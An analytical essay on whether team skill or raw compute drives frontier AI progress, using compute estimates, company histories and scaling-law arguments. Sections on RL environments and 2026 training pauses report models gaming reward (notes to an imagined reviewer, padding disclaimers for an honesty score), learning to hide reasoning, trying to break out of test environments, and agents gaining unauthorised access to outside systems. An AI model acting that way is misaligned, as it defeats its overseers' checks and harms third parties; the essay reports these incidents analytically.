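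A company's total compute also doesn't determine how much it uses for one model. Here are Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for some models from 2025, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
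| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April | 2.2 × 10^24 | 132.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April | 4.1 × 10^24 | 129.8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. But compute in this list varies more than 200-fold, and the models that used the most don't have the highest scores.

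### Meta's fall and recovery

In July 2024, Meta came close to the frontier with Llama 3.1 405B, an ordinary transformer without mixture-of-experts. Meta trained it with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the estimate for GPT-4, and described its methods in detail. Cloutier and colleagues give the model 86 points on the benchmarks of the time, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o. If Meta could get that close by using a lot of compute in a conventional way, its rivals probably didn't have a very large secret advantage in pretraining.

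OpenAI announced its first reasoning model seven weeks later. Meta's next models, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, came out in April 2025 and did not reason at length before answering. They scored well below R1, which was three months older. Maverick also scored below the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, which reached 136.5. That model did not reason at length either, but it used about 1.5 times as much compute as Maverick.

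Llama 4 Maverick took less than a tenth as much training compute as Llama 3.1 405B, although people often cite Llama 4 as a case of a rich company wasting its compute. Meta's largest Llama 4 training run was for Behemoth, a much bigger model that it trained alongside the smaller ones and used to teach them. Maverick's figure leaves out Behemoth's compute, so it understates what Maverick required. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth and never released it. Outsiders couldn't test it, so they can't tell whether the training recipe failed at that size or the model was merely too weak to justify its running costs.

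Meta then built a new team, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers enormous pay and promised the team "industry-leading levels of compute". The team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. That was one point below GPT-5.4 and 3.5 points above Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model that month.

The score shows that Meta recovered, but not that it did so as efficiently as it claims. Meta based its reported tenfold compute saving over Maverick's recipe on small models, and Epoch AI lists no training compute for Muse Spark, so outsiders can't check whether the saving held at full size. Muse Spark's improvement over Maverick also reflects RL and longer thinking, so the index can't isolate the effect of the new recipe.

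The two models also came out a year apart, and Epoch AI's best guess is that training across the field became about ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, Meta's tenfold gain over Maverick only kept pace. At the older estimate of about threefold a year, which covers pretraining alone, Meta would have caught up considerably. Under either estimate, the gain doesn't establish that Meta's recipe is better than its rivals', because Maverick was a weak model to begin with.

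### xAI, Google and Anthropic

In contrast to Google, Elon Musk's xAI had less than half as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025 but put an unusual amount into single models. Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much training compute as R1 and scored about the same. The comparison favors R1, because the listed version of Grok 3 appears to be the ordinary one rather than the one that reasons at length.

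Grok 4 is a fairer case because it was a reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that it used 7.6 times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 2.6 points higher. Even if the true ratio were a third of that, xAI would have used more compute for a weaker model. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly above Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the compute, though Moonshot had six more months of progress to draw on.

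Ho also thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Mertens and colleagues ranked xAI first among developers of large models, but their data ended in March 2025 and overstated DeepSeek's compute. But Musk founded xAI only in 2023, and two years later Grok 4 was within three points of GPT-5, so compute may have let the company get close to the frontier with less refined methods.

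In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. xAI evidently expected to gain more from the rent than from using those chips itself. It was still expanding Colossus 2, so it wasn't giving up on large models.

Google has stayed closer to the front but hasn't dominated. On Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 passed it by a fraction of a point three weeks later. Google regained the lead with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and held it for two weeks. By July, according to scaling01, Google was behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index. If owning the most chips were enough to stay ahead, Google should have had a lasting lead. But this evidence is weaker if Google DeepMind had no more compute than OpenAI, which remains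 possible.

Anthropic, by contrast, took the lead after years with a smaller budget. Its cloud bill in both 2024 and 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's, yet in June 2026 its Fable 5 had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index. Its compute was growing very quickly by then, with quarterly spending rising from around $3 billion to $6 billion in the first half of the year. Even so, its record suggests that a good team can overcome a twofold or threefold disadvantage in compute.

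### What can a handful of companies prove?

Grok 4 probably refutes the idea that more training compute always produces a better model, since one clear counterexample is enough. Measuring how much skill matters compared with compute takes many more examples, and only about five companies have had the resources to compete at the largest scale. Each has also changed its staff, methods and priorities over time.

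No Chinese developer took the lead on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025, although Chinese developers came close several times. This fits Ho's view that a tenfold shortage of compute is too much to overcome. But American companies also had better-paid researchers, more customers and earlier access to the best chips, so it's unclear how much of their lead came from compute.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are also a selected group of poorer developers. They attract attention because their models turned out well, while many companies with similar budgets are further behind. scaling01 raises the same problem about Moonshot and Z.ai, whose fast recent progress may come from risky bets that happened to succeed. The three companies show that a poorer developer can stay within months of the frontier, but not how likely a typical one is to do so.

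Meta is the closest case to a natural experiment, since the same company went from a weak model to a strong one within a year. But during that time it replaced much of its team, rebuilt its training recipe, moved compute towards frontier AI and rented more from other companies, so the recovery can't be credited to any one of these changes.

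## Which team skills turn plentiful compute into better models?

Company histories like Meta's involve many skills at once. We can see the value of each skill more easily by following an hour of chip time from when a company pays for it to when it improves a model.

Suppose two teams each have 10,000 H800 chips for 90 days. At full speed and without a break, the chips would perform 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither team gets that much:

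| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Productive time | 95% | 80% |
| Utilisation during that time | 40% | 30% |
| Training compute | 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute multiplier of the recipe | 3 | 1 |
| Effective compute | 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

Productive time is the share of the 90 days that the run spends making progress that isn't later lost. Utilisation here covers only those hours, so that stoppages aren't counted twice.

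Team A's effective compute is 0.95 × 0.40 × 3 = 1.14, which is 4.75 times Team B's 0.80 × 0.30 × 1 = 0.24. To match Team A without improving its own recipe or engineering, Team B would have to rent 47,500 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $205 million instead of $43 million.

Based on the slopes that Mertens and colleagues fitted, Team A would score about 76 to 80% on MMLU-Pro if Team B scored 70%. If effective compute at the frontier grows 50-fold a year, as Epoch AI's rough estimates imply, Team A is about five months ahead. Most of that lead comes from the recipe, since better engineering alone gives Team A only 1.58 times as much compute.

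### Keeping a large cluster busy

In a large training run, the chips exchange results after every step, so one broken chip usually stops all the others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a Meta run on 16,384 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of the stops. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

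The run was still productive more than 90% of the time, and staff had to intervene heavily only three times. Software handled the other failures. It regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and after a failure it restarts the run from the latest checkpoint on working machines. The run loses the time the restart takes, plus the work done since that checkpoint.

If each stop wastes 15 minutes, Meta's failure rate means losing about 8% of training time. With 100,000 chips, each failing just as often, training would stop every half hour and lose half its time. To keep the loss at 8%, the team would have to cut each stop to about two and a half minutes. GPT-6 Astra's cluster was at least that large, so a method that worked well for Llama 3 might have been unworkable for Astra.

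ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, kept a three-month run on 9,600 chips productive 97% of the time, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). That is much higher than Meta's figure, partly because a smaller cluster fails less often. With Meta's failure rate and 15 minutes per stop, 9,600 chips would be productive about 95% of the time. Experienced teams therefore seem to get fairly similar productive time, and Team B's 80% is closer to what a new team might get.

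Some faults don't obviously stop a training run. In a conversation OpenAI published in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team recalled a series of errors that seemed to have different causes but all came from one rarely triggered bug in PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks. The bug was in the function that adds up numbers. Replacing chips wouldn't have fixed it, and to find it someone had to suspect a function that almost everyone else in the field was using without trouble.

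Utilisation varies more than productive time. Meta achieved 38 to 43% when training Llama 3. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% in pretraining, partly because the H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100 does. For reinforcement learning (RL), they assume 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. In RL, the model spends most of its time writing attempts one token at a time, which chips do far less efficiently than processing finished text.

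Utilisation therefore has much more room to improve in RL than in pretraining. A team that raises pretraining utilisation from 40% to 45% gets an eighth more compute from the same hardware, while raising RL utilisation from 5% to 15% triples the compute it gets from its RL hardware. Skill at raising RL utilisation has become much more valuable as RL has grown from a few per cent of training compute to a large share.

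### Predicting a large run from small ones

A team can usually do only one full-size run of a new model, so it has to choose settings such as the learning rate beforehand. A learning rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high can make training unstable. The best learning rate for a small network is normally wrong for a large one.

One solution is to find a setting's best value at several small sizes and extrapolate. Another is to change the network so that the best value stays the same as the network grows. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Tensor Programs V* by adjusting each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to its width. They tuned a network with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large network outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute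 as the pretraining.

Any team can use the method because it is public, but each team still has to judge which new ideas are worth trying and whether a gain in a small network will also appear in a large one. Researchers call skill at these judgements "research taste".

Suppose two teams each have enough compute to test 100 ideas, and each useful idea cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.1. If one idea in five works for the first team and one in twenty for the second, they find 20 and 5 useful ideas. Combined, those ideas cut the compute needed by factors of 6.7 and 1.6. By choosing better ideas to test, the first team ends up needing about a quarter as much training compute as the second. The real difference would be smaller, because gains overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

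The other part of taste is knowing which results to trust, since small models and short runs can both give misleading results. A team that trusts every small trial will drop some of its best ideas and keep some bad ones.

Research taste is hard to measure from outside a company. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, credits DeepSeek with great research taste for inventing its attention method and RL algorithm. But outsiders mostly hear about the ideas that worked, so a company that tried many risky ideas and got lucky could look the same.

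### Making data and practice tasks

Better data helped Patel and Han's small models more than better model design did. A team can buy some of this data from suppliers such as Surge AI, but must still decide what to buy, check it and mix it in the right proportions.

In RL, environments play the role of data. An environment is a practice task together with the software that runs it and scores the result. A bad environment can be worse than useless, because if the model can get full marks by cheating, training rewards the cheating, and the model may learn to cheat on other tasks too.

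Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a rare account of how hard this is to prevent. In February 2026, during RL training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that hadn't mentioned one. It had also learned to add many disclaimers to raise its honesty score. Anthropic discarded three days of training, fixed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

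By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It also found that misconfigured code had caused some runs to train on the model's private reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and review process, and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could exploit. Automated checks still weren't enough, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

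Anthropic tested the effect of such defects by training a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other computers to complete its task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models did anything comparable. The experiment used a much higher concentration of bad environments than a normal run would, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

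More compute doesn't fix a flawed scoring rule and can make the problem worse, because a longer training run gives the model more chances to find the flaws. Compute can run automated reviewers, but someone still has to write a scoring rule that rewards what the team wants.

### Testing the model and building around it

Every choice so far depends on whether the team can tell that a model got better. Tests quickly become less reliable for this. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that material from the test had leaked into the training data. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then built a version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the improvement more believable, though 20 flaws is a small sample.

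A team with only the old test couldn't have told a better model from one that had memorized the answers. It might then have based its next large run on whatever change had raised the score.

Skill also matters a lot in the later training stages, as the large savings from reasoning models showed. Much of the necessary software is now free, though it may not be as good as the private versions. The *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report* describes a model built on the open base model GLM-4.5-Air and includes the developers' training software and full recipe for finetuning and RL. The developers write that open RL software still has "notable shortcomings" compared with what the leading laboratories use privately. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, because they were introducing a competitor to the existing open tools and probably couldn't have inspected the private ones.

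After training, a model also needs software to control its tools and memory. This software alone accounts for the gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, and improving it took far less compute than a larger training run would have.

### How much compute should go to experiments?

Teams find better training recipes by running experiments, which need the same chips as the final training run. In Denain and Wu's figures, final runs took only about 10 to 23% of R&D compute spending, at companies of very different sizes. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, while MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million over the periods in their filings.

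The remainder covers synthetic data and models that were never released, as well as experiments, and the Chinese figures exclude all compute for serving customers. The claim that "most compute goes to experiments", as people often shorten this, is therefore a little too strong.

The estimate for OpenAI starts from press reports of documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the rest of that year were projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubles the research cost to $2 billion, and added this to the training cost for a total of $5 billion, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training. It then estimated the cost of each released model. GPT-4.5 makes up most of the combined cost of these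 models, and its estimate assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training might have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls from about 23% to 12%. The 12% is somewhat too low, because Denain and Wu couldn't subtract the research behind those models from the total.

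Suppose a company has 100 units of compute. If it puts everything into one run with its old recipe, it gets 100 units of effective compute. If it puts 90 into experiments and 10 into the final run, the experiments must make the recipe ten times as efficient for the company to break even.

That is a lot to expect from one model's experiments. However, later models also benefit from the recipe, and the experiments may lead to something like reasoning models that the old recipe couldn't match with any reasonable amount of compute. A company also can't always use the full 100 units in one run, because it has to connect the chips and finish before its competitors move on. The best split between experiments and the final run therefore depends on how good the team is at experiments. A team that chooses experiments poorly would do better to copy a known recipe and put more compute into the final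 run.

Companies behind the frontier would be expected to do that, since they can see what worked for others. MiniMax's share fits this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu rightly draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

The figures are also getting old. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and it now uses much more RL. Either change could have changed the split substantially.

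### Getting many people's work into one model

Raffel (2025), in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, divides language model developers into camps that work on architecture, pretraining data, post-training, engineering, and the instructions and documents a finished model receives. He jokes that each camp thinks its own work is the most important. In his caricature, the engineers say "scale is all you need."

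Raffel thinks many leading models come from teams that work almost separately. One team chooses the network, another supplies the data, a third runs the training, and a fourth turns the result into a product. This makes a big project manageable, but he thinks it probably limits progress, because some of the best questions involve more than one team's work. The right way to filter pretraining text, for example, may depend on which abilities the post-training team wants to bring out. He offers this as an opinion and doesn't test it.

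Even good changes from different teams can interfere with each other. Twenty proposed changes make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, so nobody can test them all. Someone has to decide which changes go into the large training run, which wait, and when to stop adding them. The people who decide need to understand several parts of the system and have the other teams' trust when they reject a favourite idea.

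Much of this work is discovery. The people who built GPT-4.5 said it took hundreds of people and nearly all of OpenAI's effort, while one of them guessed that retraining GPT-4 would take only five to ten people. Better software explains part of the difference, and so does already knowing what works.

Management also has to be able to reassign people. In April 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining and RL to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The moves left fewer people to develop new models with the same chips.

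### Being able to run the models safely

Until 2026, a company with chips, power and a working training recipe could generally train its models without delay. That changed after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI immediately paused some uses of its most capable models in its research clusters. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, also reports a two-week pause in RL training of the latest models the company intended to release, and says its largest planned RL run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

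Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. It paused higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models. The pause lasted "several weeks", and some environments were still off on 31 August.

The companies seemed to disagree about how much had to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued on 14 August that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Anthropic later said it had paused particular environments, which is compatible with that argument but means both companies lost some training time.

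OpenAI paused training again in September because an agent got out of a supposedly offline training environment and reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Training resumed on 1 October without any internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

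| Developer | What stopped in 2026 | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, after the July incident |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, after the July incidents |
| OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | From late September to 1 October |

In the example, a two-week pause during the 90 days would cut Team A's productive time from 95% to 80%, the same as Team B's. This assumes the chips sit idle during the pause, which overstates the loss. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations while its largest run was on hold, but it also wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

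Safeguards also use compute permanently. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If inference makes up half of a training run's compute and OpenAI monitors all of it, the run needs 10% more compute. If Team A both pauses and monitors while Team B does neither, Team A's advantage falls from 4.75 to about 3.6.

Careless teams don't necessarily build better models, because Team B might have to stop for much longer after an accident, or lose permission to continue. The useful skill is building robust environments and models that behave well enough that the team rarely has to stop. Anthropic suspects that its clean-up in the spring prevented worse incidents, though it has an interest in thinking so.

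Plentiful compute also helps developers secure their training environments. OpenAI used a great deal of compute to run agents that attacked its environments, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected to the internet. OpenAI also built an offline collection of web pages so that models could practise browsing. A smaller company could do less of this, but it would also have fewer systems to protect.

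### What can a company buy?

A new team can buy some of these skills. Cloud companies sell access to clusters that they maintain, data firms sell practice tasks, and outside organisations test models. Published work such as *Tensor Programs V* is free. The team should therefore be able to avoid many of Team B's losses in utilisation and productive time, though probably not on its first very large run.

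A company can also hire people who already know a better recipe. Ho notes that the richest companies often poach researchers from each other, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. An experienced hire may know which ideas failed at their last employer, which can save many expensive trials.

Other skills are hard to acquire by hiring one person. The relationship between small trials and large runs depends on the company's own software, data and network design, and a team learns how far to trust it by making forecasts and checking the results. Reviewing thousands of RL environments or choosing among 20 competing changes takes shared standards as well as talent. Meta's quick return to the frontier suggests that a rich company can rebuild even these skills within about a year, but Meta already had clusters, software and staff.

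In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *The Main Resource Is the Human*, a survey of more than 400 AI researchers by Musser, Gelles and colleagues. Respondents generally considered talent more important than compute to the success of their projects, and with a bigger budget they were more inclined to hire people than to buy computing power. Those who used the most compute worried more about not having enough.

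The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents came from the whole field, and few were training models near the frontier. Researchers also have a reason to rate researchers highly. The answer also depends on what a team already has. A university group whose experiments fit on a few chips may gain more from another good colleague than from more machines, while a company with hundreds of strong researchers waiting for chips may well prefer the machines. If every team had ample compute, more of them would be in the university group's position.

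## Would a skilled team's lead last if everyone had ample compute?

If chips were plentiful, a team with better methods should still build a better model than its rivals. How long it would stay ahead depends on how quickly the rivals learn those methods. The size of the lead also depends more than one might expect on what people measure.

### One lead on different scales

Suppose two teams have equal compute, and the more skilled team's recipe has a compute multiplier of 5. The rival never learns the recipe. Both teams' compute then grows 100-fold, and later another 100-fold.

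In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, avoidable loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.154 when compute is split optimally between parameters and text. A skilled team with five times its rival's effective compute therefore has 1 − 5^(−0.154), or 22%, less avoidable loss. If the rival's avoidable loss is 0.25, the skilled team leads by 0.055. Giving both teams a hundred times more compute roughly halves their avoidable losses, and therefore the lead.

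The lead doesn't shrink in log-odds as compute grows. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789, so a skill advantage equivalent to five times the compute adds 0.789 × log10(5), or about 0.55, at any budget. Their lower slope for large models gives a lead of about 0.33.

A third answer comes from the length of task a model can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this length as a power of effective compute, and its figures imply an exponent of about 0.5. Task length grew about 3.3-fold a year, OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate, and the paper estimates that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by another 3.5 each year.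 With an exponent of 0.5, a multiplier of 5 lets a model complete tasks 2.2 times as long, and 100 times the compute lets it complete tasks 10 times as long.

Here is the skilled team's lead on each scale, if the rival starts with an exam score of 50% and a task length of one hour:

| Compute for each team | Loss | Log-odds | Exam score | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.055 | 0.55 | 13 points (63% against 50%) | 1.2 hours (2.2 against 1) |
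| 100 times more | 0.027 | 0.55 | 6.5 points (89.4% against 82.9%) | 12 hours (22 against 10) |
| 10,000 times more | 0.013 | 0.55 | 1.7 points (97.6% against 95.9%) | 124 hours (224 against 100) |

The lead looks steady in log-odds but nearly gone in exam scores, even though the score is just the log-odds converted to a percentage. At the end, the rival's model still makes 1.7 times as many mistakes as the skilled team's, and whether that matters depends on how serious the mistakes are.

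The length of task a model can complete can grow quickly even while its accuracy per step improves slowly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) works out the simplest case, in which every step is equally hard and the model can't correct its mistakes. To complete half of all 8-step tasks, a model must get each step right about 92% of the time. For 16 steps it needs about 96%, and for 32 steps about 98%. Each doubling of task length requires a smaller improvement than the last. Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, and their accuracy changes over a long task, so these numbers are only illustrative.

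The evidence is weakest for the task-length column. Whitfill and colleagues checked their power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and inferred task length from other benchmarks for most of the data. A straight line on logarithmic axes fitted well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but the points levelled off somewhat at the top. Adjusting for how each family split its compute between parameters and text reduced the levelling. They don't regard the result as decisive. The simple model of independent steps also gives a much lower exponent, 0.154 instead of 0.5. The lead would still widen, but each hundredfold increase in compute would only double it, from 17 minutes to 34.

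### The argument that weaker developers catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that diminishing returns will make developers' models converge in capability even if their budgets keep diverging. They imagine two developers who each start with $1,000 of training compute, about 10^20 FLOP. One spends $1,000 on every new model, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. For both, chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective and algorithms 2.8 times more efficient each year.

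The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the big developer's 14-fold. On their scaling curve, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls. After ten years the big developer is spending around $340 million on a run, and its lead is down to about 0.09. If the lead shrinks like this even when one developer has several hundred thousand times more effective compute, the lead from a skilled team's fivefold advantage should shrink too.

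Extending the calculation to twenty years cuts the lead to 0.01, but the big developer would then be spending over $100 trillion on a single run. That doesn't defeat the argument, because the loss difference changed little when Gundlach and colleagues modeled spending growth slowing or stopping after five years.

A more serious problem is that the model assumes everyone has the same algorithms, so it leaves out the advantage a skilled team has over its rivals. The curve also describes learning from a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning or for models trained on their own output.

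Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence from real models. The best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best models at any price. But a cheap model can come from the same company as the expensive one, so this is little evidence that weaker developers are catching up. When they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow, though they considered the data inconclusive.

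A small difference in loss can also be easier to notice than its size suggests. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% risk of error. By their formula, the observer would need about 48 tokens to detect the skilled team's initial lead of 0.055. After 10,000 times more compute, the lead falls to 0.013, and detecting it would still take only about 200 tokens. An ordinary reader is far from an ideal observer, but the two models could still be told apart in principle.

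### Does useful performance have a ceiling?

A year later, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson narrowed their claim in a paper they co-wrote with others. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, provided that more compute never makes the result worse. On a measure without a limit, the gap usually persists. It closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

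That rule applies when a rival's compute falls ever further behind. A fixed multiplier on compute is a smaller advantage. It gives a steady lead on measures that rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, such as log-odds, and a shrinking lead on measures that flatten out more than that.

Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks her agent's work every few hours and wants it to make fewer errors between checks. Its accuracy can't exceed 100%, so in time she will hardly notice which company's model she uses. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, so he will keep preferring the leading model.

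Fogelson and colleagues also sketch what happens to a developer that keeps spending what GPT-4 cost while frontier spending triples every year. Under their assumptions, the frontier model's advantage on one-hour tasks falls from about 34 percentage points in late 2026 to about 3 in 2033, while its lead in task length grows from several hours to more than 14,000. They stress that this illustrates the mathematics and isn't a forecast.

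Competition can keep a lead valuable even when performance has a ceiling. A phone can now beat any human chess player, so the strongest program has no advantage for someone who only wants to beat people, but it still has one against other programs. In some games, a player's rating rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, so the odds of winning depend on the ratio between the players' compute. If the odds were equal to that ratio, a team with a multiplier of 5 would win five games in six against a team with the same amount of compute, however large that amount was. This would hold until both teams approached perfect play.

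### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) agree in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that abilities spread, but they expect the leader to stay ahead. Cheaper chips and better algorithms let more developers reach a given level of performance (the "access effect"). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also let each developer achieve more with its existing budget (the "performance effect").

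Suppose some ability needs 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, and three developers start with 10^26, 10^25 and 10^23. If efficiency improves tenfold a year for all of them, they reach the ability after one, two and four years. When the smallest developer gets there, the largest has 10^30 FLOP of effective compute and may have found several newer abilities. The smaller developers therefore catch up on any one ability, but the largest stays at the frontier throughout.

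Pilz and colleagues describe the leader as whoever invests most in compute. If budgets were equal, a better recipe would have the same effect. The skilled team would have five times the effective compute of its rivals and would reach each new ability about five months before them if the frontier's effective compute kept growing 50-fold a year. If compute stopped growing and only recipes improved, the lead would lengthen to about 8 months if recipes improved tenfold a year, and to nearly 18 months if they improved threefold.

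Pilz and colleagues disagree with Gundlach and colleagues less than it first appears, because both groups accept that the leader's advantage shrinks near a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. A ceiling can also be practical rather than technical. A voice assistant that only has to recognise a fixed list of commands doesn't become more useful when its model learns rarer words.

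A company can also keep its market after losing its technical lead, which outsiders may mistake for lasting skill. It may have built the model into products that customers don't want to leave, or it may have enough customers to run the model more cheaply than a newcomer could.

### Methods that gain from scale

So far the multiplier has stayed at 5, but some methods become more valuable as compute grows. Suppose the skilled team's method has a compute exponent 10% higher than its rival's. If the multiplier starts at 5, it rises to 7.9 when both teams get 100 times more compute, and to 12.6 after another 100-fold increase. At the same conversion rate as before, the lead in log-odds grows from 0.55 to 0.71 and then to 0.87.

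The lead in loss still shrinks, but the first hundredfold increase in compute cuts it by about 39% instead of 51%. Scale-dependent methods can therefore make a steady lead grow on some measures while the lead narrows on others. Fogelson and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own argument.

If compute were plentiful, choosing the wrong method would therefore set a team back more. A team that had stayed with LSTMs, for example, would have fallen further behind with every new cluster. But a growing lead is easier to see, and it gives rivals a stronger reason to find out what the leader is doing.

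### How long does a method stay secret?

Companies don't announce that they have kept a method secret, so the evidence comes mostly from how quickly others match their results. Cloutier and colleagues write that "nothing stays secret forever" and describe a repeated pattern in which one laboratory jumps ahead, others work out how, and the gap closes. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, compared with five to six months in the agent period.

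These figures could overestimate how long a method stays secret, because a rival may understand it months before finishing training a model that uses it, and most of the open developers also had less compute. They could also be underestimates. Some of the open developers learned from the leader's outputs through distillation, which can transfer an ability without revealing how the leader produced it. The leader also has the method before anyone outside sees the model. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

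Secrecy and the pace of research together determine how large a lead can stay. If a leader's recipe improves tenfold a year and its rivals learn everything six months late, the leader is always ahead by a factor of 10^0.5, or 3.2. Other combinations work the same way:

| Rivals learn each method after | Lead if recipes improve threefold a year | Lead if they improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
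| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 months | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 8.5 months | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 18 months | 5.2 | 32 |

With delays of five to eight and a half months, the skilled team would keep a multiplier of roughly 1.6 to 5, but only if it continued to invent new methods. A team that found one excellent method and then stopped would lose its whole advantage once the others learned it.

A fivefold lead might also come partly from luck. Based on figures from Mertens and colleagues, two models from the same large developer typically differ in efficiency by a factor of about 4, so one outstanding model is weak evidence that its developer can repeat the success.

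### Publication, hiring and pay

Companies have become less willing to publish. In 2019 OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 included almost none of this. Pilz and colleagues thought efficiency improvements were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Chinese developers have since published important methods along with their models, so that judgement now looks too narrow.

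When a researcher changes jobs, the old and new employers both have the methods the researcher knows, whereas a company that sells its chips no longer has them. Hiring a leading team's researchers therefore does more to shrink its lead in existing methods than to transfer that lead to the new employer. The old employer also loses whatever the researcher would have invented next, which may be the greater loss for a team whose lead depends on continual invention.

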